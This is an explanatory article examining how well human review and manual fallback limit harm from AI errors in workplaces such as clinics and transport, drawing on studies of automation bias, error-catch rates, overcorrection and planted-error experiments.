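# Do human review and manual fallback reduce the harm from AI errors at work?

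## What human review and manual fallback are

Human review and manual fallback are two safeguards that organisations use to limit the harm when AI systems go wrong at work. In human review, also called human-in-the-loop verification, a person checks what the AI has produced or is about to do, and can accept, change or reject it. Manual fallback is a prepared way to stop using the AI and have people take over the work. Hospitals, law firms, government offices and transport companies rely on one or both.

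In human review, a person checks AI output that looks finished but may be wrong, while manual fallback means people do the work themselves when the system has stopped or somebody has decided to stop it. For example, many clinics now use an AI scribe, software that records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the medical record. The doctor reviews the draft, corrects it and signs it. If the scribe goes offline, the doctor types the notes until it works again.

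Such notes contain errors that reviewers need to catch. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months. The physicians graded 356 of the drafts and found that 18% left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained something the AI had made up. They thought 5.3% contained an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

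It is harder to tell how well the physicians' ordinary review worked. Of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, physicians left 14.9% unedited. They may have signed some of these carelessly, but they found no fault in 68% of the drafts they graded, so many of the unedited notes probably needed no edits. The error figures also include only errors the physicians noticed.

Researchers often treat human review and manual fallback as parts of "human oversight". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) names them separately, saying that people can detect inadequate outputs and can serve as a fallback when an AI system fails. The distinction is useful because an organisation can have a diligent reviewer but no plan for an outage, or the reverse.

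### Forms of review

The scribe is an example of approval before an action, where nothing should happen until a person agrees. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls for this kind of approval. Its advice to clinicians, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, adds that they should check the notes every time, soon enough to review them properly, and correct any mistake before it enters the record.

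Some work doesn't pause for approval, so a person has to monitor the AI while it acts. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of air traffic control in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Software predicts conflicts between aircraft and suggests new routes, and the controller reviews each suggestion by accepting or overriding it. The aircraft keep moving while the controller decides, so an error noticed late may be as bad as one never noticed.

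In an audit, someone examines a batch of finished work. This often comes too late to help the person whose case went wrong, but it can reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as a hiring tool giving low scores to applicants who speak English as a second language. An organisation can combine audit with approval. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) asks doctors to check each summary an AI scribe writes, ideally as the consultation ends, and to keep notes on good and bad summaries for meetings about the scribe's performance.

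In a second independent reading, a person works through the case without seeing the AI's answer, and any disagreement triggers a closer look. For example, a radiologist might read a scan before opening the AI's report. Unlike approval, this prevents the radiologist from simply going along with the AI. But it requires a full human reading of every case, which is much of the labour that the AI may have been bought to save.

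Selective review, by contrast, sends people only the cases that the AI marks as uncertain, so they don't have to check everything. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to review 82 AI-graded test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with other strategies, such as concentrating on borderline grades. But a borderline grade is not necessarily one the AI marks as uncertain, and selective review works only if the AI tends to mark its errors as uncertain. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* warns of models that fail silently, with confident but incorrect outputs. Selective review would not send those outputs to a person.

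Whatever form human review takes, somebody has to know whether it happened. A radiotherapy department in Perth, Australia, used AI to outline organs on scans, a step in planning where to aim the radiation. Rusanov, Ebert and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy*, report that staff were at first sometimes confused about whether anyone had checked the AI's outlines before a plan went through.

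### Forms of fallback

Road-vehicle engineers have probably defined fallback most carefully. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2023) defines it as the process that keeps the whole driving task going when the automation stops working. This definition is broader than manual fallback because in some vehicles the automated system carries out the fallback itself.

When an automated vehicle can't continue its trip, it has to stop safely. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt where it is. The office equivalent is to freeze a queue of automated payments. But stopping can also cause harm. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, a study of AI in breast screening, lists system shutdowns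 as a risk because they could delay diagnoses.

Handing over to a person keeps the work moving if the person is ready. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), an international standard, describes cars that do all the driving under certain conditions but need a "fallback-ready user" to take over when something fails. If that user doesn't respond, the car may stop in its lane. Under the standard, a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. Likewise, a doctor named in a written procedure as the reviewer or the backup may not do the job.

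A third option is to switch to another system. The Perth department had to do this when a regulatory change made its outlining tool temporarily unavailable. A substitute from a different vendor kept the department running, but Rusanov and colleagues report that staff had to make more frequent and more serious corrections. In one informal comparison, the old tool scored 8 out of 10 for accuracy and the new one scored 5.

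The last form is a return to manual work. *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* describes staff who write on paper while the hospital's computer system is down, then spend a long time after their shift copying everything in. That system involved no AI, but a clinic that lost both its AI and its records system would face much the same chore. Organisations can also arrange fallbacks in steps, which *Domain Knowledge Plus AI Fluency* illustrates with a laminated card beside an AI triage tablet, with green for stable power and the full model, amber for unreliable power and a lighter model, and red for a blackout and paper.

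Unlike an outage, a wrong answer usually isn't obvious. If the AI is still running and producing confident mistakes, nobody will start the manual fallback until a reviewer, an automated alarm or an injured customer reveals the problem. Manual fallback therefore often depends on human review.

### How reviewers go wrong

Six terms describe most of the ways in which a person can misjudge an AI's output. The examples are invented.

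| Term | Meaning | Example at work |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong | A pharmacist approves the software's dose although the chart on the same screen shows kidney disease |
| Automation complacency | Reduced checking of a system that has usually been reliable | A clerk who has seen 500 correct invoices scrolls past the next one |
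| Error of commission | Acting on wrong AI advice | A recruiter rejects a qualified applicant because of a mistaken low score |
| Error of omission | Missing a problem because the AI did not flag it | A lawyer overlooks a harmful clause that the contract checker left unmarked |
| Overcorrection | Changing a correct AI output into a wrong one | A translator "fixes" a technical term that the AI had right |
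| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting automated advice more often than its accuracy warrants | After one bad route, a dispatcher ignores every later suggestion, most of them good |

These ideas came largely from research on aviation and on process control, which is the running of power stations and industrial plants. Lisanne Bainbridge set out the "ironies of automation" in process control in 1983. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition of automation bias, from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of mistake, errors of commission and errors of omission.

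Bias and complacency overlap, but they differ partly in when they occur. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, complacency is worst when the system has generally been reliable and the person is doing several tasks at once near the end of a shift. Computer logs usually can't be used to distinguish the two, because they record that the reviewer accepted a wrong output but not whether the reviewer read it and deferred to it or never looked at it.

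Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction, through overcorrection and algorithm aversion, so simple remedies are risky. Telling staff to distrust the AI may reduce errors of commission but lead them to reject more good advice. Over time, relying on automation can also cause deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided. A bookkeeper who hasn't reconciled accounts by hand for three years may be worse at spotting the software's mistakes and at doing the job when the software is down.

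### What studies measure, and against what

A claim that review "works" can mean that it catches errors, makes final decisions more accurate, or reduces harm to people. Most studies measure one or both of the first two.

The usual measure of errors caught is the catch rate, the share of AI errors that the reviewer detects and corrects. Calculating it requires the total number of errors, which nobody knows in everyday work. Even careful counts differ. The Davis physicians found some fault in about a third of their drafts, while *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites a study that found at least one error in 70%. To have a known total, researchers often use planted errors, which they or managers insert deliberately to see whether reviewers catch them.

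The number of edits is a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch, because reviewers also edit for other reasons. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 patient visits and found that clinicians corrected facts, but also added specialist detail and condensed the text. A catch rate also means little without a description of the errors. A cardiology clinic reports in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that its scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. Any doctor will catch that, but a plausible wrong dose is much easier to miss.

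The accuracy of the final decision is a broader measure than the catch rate because it also counts the reviewer's own mistakes. A reviewer who corrects eight of ten AI errors but changes five correct answers to wrong ones has a catch rate of 80%, but reduces the total number of errors by only three.

An AI error that a clinician accepts does not always harm the patient. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted the computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients were unnecessarily treated with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Some accepted errors therefore did not lead to treatment, and some patients who took the drugs needlessly will have been unharmed. Whether an error causes harm depends heavily on correction time, the time from an AI error to the moment someone stops or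 reverses its effects. For example, a wrong prescription does not injure the patient if a pharmacist notices it before the patient collects it.

Fewer studies measure harm than error, presumably because harm is rarer, slower to appear and harder to trace to a cause, but it is still the outcome that matters most. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe, and a high rate of catching errors doesn't establish that it does so.

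The measured effect of human review also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that an AI working alone gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, a person working alone gets 6 wrong, and the AI with a human reviewer gets 8 wrong. The reviewed AI makes two fewer errors than the AI alone, two more than the person alone, and eight more than an error-free AI would.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed medicines in a simulated system with correct computer alerts, incorrect alerts or none. In the simpler scenarios, correct alerts reduced errors of omission by 38.3% compared with no alerts, and incorrect alerts increased them by 33.3%. Comparing only correct with incorrect alerts would have shown a much larger difference, without separating the benefit of correct alerts from the harm of incorrect ones. A hospital needs to compare reviewed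 AI with unreviewed AI when deciding whether to drop its reviewers, and with staff working alone when deciding whether to buy the AI at all.

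## The argument for these safeguards and how much harm they could remove

The case for human review is that AI makes mistakes and people who know the work can often spot them. For a review to reduce harm, though, five things have to be true:

1. The AI errs in ways that a person can recognise.
2. The person has information that the AI lacks.
3. The person actually looks.
4. The person has the time and the power to act.
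5. The correction improves the outcome.

How far these premises hold depends on the job. A clerk who compares AI-typed totals with the invoices can recognise almost any error, because the right answer is on the page. A gradual decline in quality is much harder to see. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with an AI whose reliability was falling. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing the decline, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

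Often the best reason to keep a person involved is that they know things the AI doesn't, though a reviewer can sometimes help just by thinking about the case differently. According to an economics paper co-written by Joshua Gans, decisions often involve considerations that are hard to digitise, and prior knowledge helps people anticipate what will happen in unusual circumstances. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient tends to play down pain. This advantage probably shrinks as organisations give their AI systems access to more of their records.

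Whether reviewers look for AI errors and can act on them depends heavily on the employer. Gaube and colleagues list similar conditions: the relevant clues must be available, and the overseer must notice them, interpret them correctly, and have a feasible way to intervene at that moment. A junior official who spots a wrong benefit decision but isn't allowed to reopen the case doesn't prevent any harm.

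Small weaknesses at each step of human review add up. Suppose a reviewer looks properly at 80% of the AI's errors, recognises 85% of those, can act in time on 90% of the ones recognised, and gets the correction right 98% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a catch rate of 60%, so two in five errors get through even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time.

Manual fallback reduces harm only if somebody notices that the AI has failed, enough people still know how to do the work, and their work does less harm than letting the AI continue or leaving the work undone.

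### Bainbridge's objection

The classic objection comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operators the tasks they couldn't automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

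Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator may have no good way to tell which of its decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task".

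Taking over is hard because operators lose skills they don't use, and because a person who has only been watching doesn't know enough about what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behavior. A takeover also tends to happen when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the same skills.

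Later accidents fit the argument well. Strauch (2017), in a retrospective also titled *Ironies of Automation*, describes a cruise ship whose navigation system was making unexpectedly wide turns because senior officers had entered unsuitable settings. The second mate, who didn't know about the settings, followed the standard advice and switched to manual steering, which made the ship swing more and more widely. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

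Bainbridge proposed several remedies, including alarms, automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that is impossible. These help but have limits. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, alarms went off in the control room almost immediately. Strauch reports that the operators misread them for more than 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps, which pushed more oil out.

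Another reply is that much AI review differs from monitoring an industrial plant. A draft contract stays the same while a lawyer reads it, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Checking work can also be much easier than producing it. An AI may search case law far faster than a lawyer can, but the lawyer needs only a minute to find out whether a cited case exists. The objection is therefore strongest against live monitoring and weaker against document approval, unless the employer allows so little time per document that reviewers have to rush.

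Organisations can also have people review only the cases where the AI is uncertain. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that this was the best policy. It spares reviewers the long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, but errors the AI makes confidently still go unreviewed.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) replies more generally that safety engineers tend to treat human variability as a liability, although it is indispensable. Training, procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to unforeseen circumstances. This is a good reason to keep people in the system, but a weaker reason to expect them to notice a particular error.

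### A simple model of harm

Whether review is worthwhile depends on how much harm it removes and how much it adds. Let *e* be the AI's error rate and *h* the average harm from an error. Without review, the expected harm per case is

*e·h*.

If the catch rate is *d*, a share 1 − *d* of the errors still does harm. Overcorrection spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs, and each of these causes harm *k*. Finally, review has a cost *c* per case, in the same units as the harm. With review, the expected harm per case is

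*e·(1 − d)·h + (1 − e)·f·k + c*.

Review is worthwhile if the harm it removes, *e·d·h*, is greater than what it adds, (1 − *e*)·*f·k* + *c*. Suppose for simplicity that an overcorrection is as harmful as an AI error (*h* = *k*) and that review costs nothing (*c* = 0). The condition becomes *e·d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*, or, after collecting the terms in *e*,

*e > f/(d + f)*.

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. If the AI makes errors less often than this, reviewing its work increases the number of errors.

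For example, suppose an AI drafts 10,000 documents and gets 4% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors but spoil 1% of the correct documents. These numbers are illustrative, as are the others in the table below. Without review, there are 400 errors. The reviewers fix 240 and miss 160, but they also put errors into 96 of the 9,600 correct documents, which leaves 256 errors, 36% fewer than without review. At these catch and spoil rates, review breaks even when the AI gets about 1.6% of documents wrong.

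Now suppose that a better AI gets only 0.5% of the documents wrong, and that the reviewers, who now seldom see an error, catch 40% of the errors. They fix 20 of the 50 errors and add about 100, which leaves about 130. That is fewer than the 256 that remained after review with the previous AI, but without review there would be only 50.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Overcorrection rate | Errors without review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
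|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60% | 1% | 400 | 160 | 96 | 256 |
| 4% | 30% | 1% | 400 | 280 | 96 | 376 |
| 0.5% | 40% | 1% | 50 | 30 | about 100 | about 130 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 1% | 50 | 20 | about 100 | about 120 |
| 0.5% | 40% | 0.1% | 50 | 30 | about 10 | about 40 |

The table includes a 30% catch rate because real rates can be that low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages.

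With the better AI, overcorrection matters more than the catch rate because there are 199 correct documents for every wrong one. Raising the catch rate from 40% back to 60% prevents only ten errors, while cutting overcorrection to 0.1% prevents about 90. At a catch rate of 40%, review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers spoil fewer than about one correct document in 500. Reviewers might manage that if they change only what a source document contradicts, but probably not if they rewrite whatever sounds odd. Overcorrection won't necessarily disappear as AI improves. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a general finding that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but not by as much as they should.

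AI errors and overcorrections often do unequal harm, which can reverse the conclusion. If a pharmacist wrongly questions a correct dose, it usually leads to a phone call, whereas a wrong dose that nobody questions may put someone in hospital. With the better AI, reviewers remove 20 errors and add about 100, so review still reduces total harm if an AI error is more than about five times as harmful as an overcorrection.

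Review also takes time. At two minutes each, checking all 10,000 documents takes about 333 hours, or 2.3 hours for each error removed in the first example. That much work is easier to justify for radiotherapy plans than for internal newsletters. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding which fields of a scanned financial document to check. A person should review a field only if its probability of being correct is below 1 − *r* − *c/L*, where *r* is the chance that it is still wrong after review, *c* is the cost of a check and *L* is the loss from an error. If *r* is 1%, a check costs $2 and an error costs $500, fields less than 98.6% likely to be right are worth checking. If an error costs $50, the threshold falls to 95%. A company that uses one confidence threshold for every field will therefore check some too often and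 others too rarely.

Some models assume that reviewers make no mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does this to isolate the effects of other variables. The assumption makes *d* equal to 1 and *f* equal to 0, so the break-even error rate is zero and review can never increase the number of errors. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but a manager who used the same assumption to justify a review team would be assuming that review works, which is what they need to show.

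The calculation seems to work when its inputs can be measured. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applies a similar calculation to software that checks an AI's claims about chemistry. For molecular formulas, 22% of the claims were wrong at first. The software detected 82% of those errors and repaired 97% of the ones it detected, while introducing almost no errors into correct claims. The calculation predicts that 4.5% of claims will still be wrong, and the researchers observed about 4%. Human reviewers are less consistent than software, so their detection and repair rates are harder to treat as constants.

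### Why rare errors may be harder to catch

The examples assumed that the catch rate falls as errors become rarer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, offers one explanation. In this theory, a reviewer's sensitivity is how well they can tell wrong documents from right ones, and their criterion is how suspicious a document has to look before they act. When errors are rare, most documents that look slightly suspicious are fine, so a sensible reviewer will want stronger evidence before changing one. The catch rate then falls even though the reviewer's sensitivity hasn't changed.

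But a stricter criterion should also reduce overcorrection, so the example may have been too pessimistic in holding overcorrection at 1%. Suppose reviewers' suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct documents and one for wrong ones. A reviewer who starts with a 60% catch rate and 1% overcorrection, then becomes stricter and catches only 40%, will spoil 0.23% of the correct documents. With the better AI, that leaves about 53 errors in 10,000 documents, nearly the same as no review. Errors are lowest with an even stricter criterion, at which the reviewer catches only 22% of them and 43 remain. A low catch rate therefore does not prove that a reviewer is careless, but it does mean that the review removes few errors.

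Research on rare targets supports much of this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for something, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include.

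The effect also appears among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, so that about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference could be chance. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways too, but the gap in misses resembles an earlier laboratory result, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets fell from half of the images to 1%.

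It is less clear how far this applies to someone checking AI-written text. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and most office reviewers don't get that feedback. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the effect reversed, and they began to count milder cases as targets when clear ones became scarce. A reviewer who reacted this way would miss fewer errors than the search experiments suggest, but might overcorrect more.

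Reviewers may also make less effort, and this can be rational. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to minimise total time, including time later spent on missed errors. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to fix and 600 to deal with if missed, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that point, the worker does best to check just enough that 0.85% of drafts still go out wrong. This implies a catch rate of 79% if the AI gets 4% of drafts wrong, but only 15% if it gets 1% wrong. Improving the AI therefore saves time but does not reduce errors in the finished work until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked.

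Misjudging the AI's reliability makes this worse. In the same example, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it is can save about 12 minutes of work per task, which is all their own timesheet will show, but lose 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors.

Lijo's ideal worker cares about the harm from missed errors, but at work that harm often falls on a colleague or a customer. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show that workers whose interests differ from the institution's can rationally delegate too much and check too little, even without automation bias. Paying people to check becomes harder as the AI improves. Suppose a careful check takes a dollar's worth of effort and the employer pays a bonus for each error found. To make checking worthwhile, even for a reviewer who finds every error, the bonus has to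 be at least $25 when 4% of outputs are wrong and $200 when 0.5% are. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this general problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, it can lead a rational manager to accept occasional failures or even to prefer a less reliable AI. The article recommends AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, so that people know where to look.

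### Whether a second reviewer helps

Adding a second reviewer is an obvious remedy for missed errors. If two people each miss 40% and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). But people tend to miss the same things, because some errors are harder to see and because colleagues share training, screens and deadlines. If each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

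*m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)*.

With *m* at 40% and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss an error is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%. If one reviewer misses an error, the other has a 70% chance of missing it too, compared with 40% if their misses were independent. The second reviewer therefore catches 30% of the errors the first missed, half of the 60% expected under independence.

A second reviewer can also overcorrect. In the example with 400 errors, two independent reviewers would miss only 64. But if every change by either reviewer stands, and each spoils a different random 1% of the correct documents, they will add 191 errors. The total is then 255, almost the same as the 256 left by one reviewer. If the reviewers' misses are correlated, the total is 303. So a second reviewer may be of little use unless the two discuss their disagreements or somebody else settles them.

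Having several people vote can increase misses. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancer, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. This is to be expected, because a vote amplifies whatever most people do. In most of the other conditions, where individuals were usually right, voting reduced errors.

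Reviewers who differ from each other should be more useful than several who are alike. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a range of AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. Every system missed the other seven, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which combining the systems' results would also have increased.

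### How delay reduces the benefit

So far the model has left out the time it takes to correct an error. Sometimes the harm grows steadily until the error is corrected, as when an AI wrongly stops someone's benefits and the rent goes unpaid for another week. In other cases, such as a wrong prescription, the correction must come by a certain time to prevent the harm.

Queues can make correction slow even when each correction is quick. Suppose 50 operators help automated vehicles that get stuck, and each operator handles one request a minute. A blackout like the one that stalled driverless cars in San Francisco in December 2025 might then bring in 200 requests a minute for 30 minutes. The operators would clear 1,500 of those 6,000 requests in that time, leaving 4,500 waiting. Even if no more arrived, clearing the rest would take another 90 minutes, so the last vehicle in the queue would wait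 90 minutes for help that takes one minute.

The average wait in this example is 45 minutes. If help is useful only within 15 minutes, it arrives in time only for requests made in the first five minutes of the surge, or 1,000 of the 6,000. Operators who would normally resolve 60% of problems correctly would then resolve only 10% correctly in time. If traffic returns to its ordinary 40 requests a minute after the surge, the operators can clear only ten backlogged requests a minute, so the backlog takes another seven and a half hours to clear.

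Average workload does not predict this delay. Working around the clock, the same team could handle 72,000 requests a day, 12 times the number in the surge. Doubling the team to 100 would cut the longest wait from 90 minutes to 30, but most of those people would have little to do on a normal day. It may be cheaper to design vehicles that can wait safely, or to respond to the most dangerous situations first.

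Overload can also be permanent. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) points out that reviewers can check everything properly only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs fits within the time they have. Beyond that, they have to skip items or rush. Naito cites evidence that when promotions leave patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. AI can increase the load quickly. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito's argument applies mainly where anyone can submit work for review. A hospital that controls its own caseload may be able to keep up.

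Manual fallback is also limited by how much work staff can handle. If an office's AI answers 200 requests a minute and its staff can answer only 50, they can't take over all the work, however skilled they are. The office needs to have extra people available or decide in advance which requests can wait.

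## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, along with ChatGPT's advice on each. The researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians, chosen at random. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically, and they were free to ignore ChatGPT. Even so, those who received the flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7.

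The score covers the physicians' reasoning as well as their answers. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), lists points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the top diagnosis and sensible next steps. On the top diagnosis alone, the group given flawed advice scored 76.1% and the other group 90.5%.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong answer because the group with flawed advice still got good advice on three of its six cases. If its physicians did as well on those as the other group did, they scored about 23 points lower on each of the three cases with planted errors. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, those who did consult it scored about 33 points lower on each case with planted errors.

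The control group received AI advice too, but theirs was good. Since nobody in the trial worked without AI, the trial does not show that faulty AI is worse than none. The flawed advice, half of which was sound, helped the physicians a little if they would have scored 70% by themselves, but hurt them if they would have scored 80%. The trial also cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped, since everyone took it. It does show that trained physicians who are free to ignore an AI still fail to correct many of its errors.

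Other experiments, which also measured how professionals do without AI, show that wrong advice can leave them worse off than no advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing the opinion of a fictitious AI. When the opinion was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct choices of treatment or referral by 29, while the doctors became slightly more confident. The doctors had already given an answer before seeing the opinion, so at least 24% of their diagnoses must have gone from right to wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their baseline. Showing them an explanation of the AI's prediction raised this only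 to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Checking a draft differs slightly from weighing advice because the reviewer has to notice a mistake in otherwise usable text. Physicians seem to find this hard too. In the simulation mentioned earlier, they caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in hospital pilots nearly always had to edit such drafts before sending them. The two findings are compatible because many edits don't correct errors.

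### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

People may accept a wrong answer because a machine produced it, or just because it is already written down. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tried to separate these explanations in an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong, because the work had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers, at random, that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

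The researchers measured the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of three points. For harsh marks, the average gap was 1.4 points under the "colleague" label and 1.6 under the "AI" label. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, region and background, the AI label added 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. For lenient marks, the average gaps were 1.9 and 1.8 points respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant.

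The 22% amounts to only 0.3 marks out of ten, with a confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.5, and the teachers also let much of the error stand when they thought a colleague had made it. They only had to count the correct answers and double the number, but their marks were still more than a point away from the fair mark on average. Some of this may be honest disagreement about marking, but much of it seems to come from teachers being drawn towards the number already on the page. An organisation that replaced the AI with a junior colleague would still have most of the same problem.

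The finding that the label mattered only for harsh marks is also less certain than it looks. For lenient marks, the confidence interval for the label's effect runs from a reduction of 0.6 points to an increase of 0.4, so the effect could be as large as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

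The AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by roughly half a point among teachers under 51, teachers with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers, and those who rated their own technological literacy highly. The effect was small and could have been zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. Several of the confidence intervals overlap, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

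In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou offers an explanation for why a harsh AI would be more convincing: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result. The teachers rated the grader after giving their own mark, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when it was harsh, although the difference was smaller then.

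The teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade, at about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Doubts about AI in general evidently don't guarantee that a person will challenge a particular output.

### Errors that the AI made by itself

Planted errors are limited to those researchers think of, and they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Researchers can instead use an imperfect AI and observe what people do when it is wrong.

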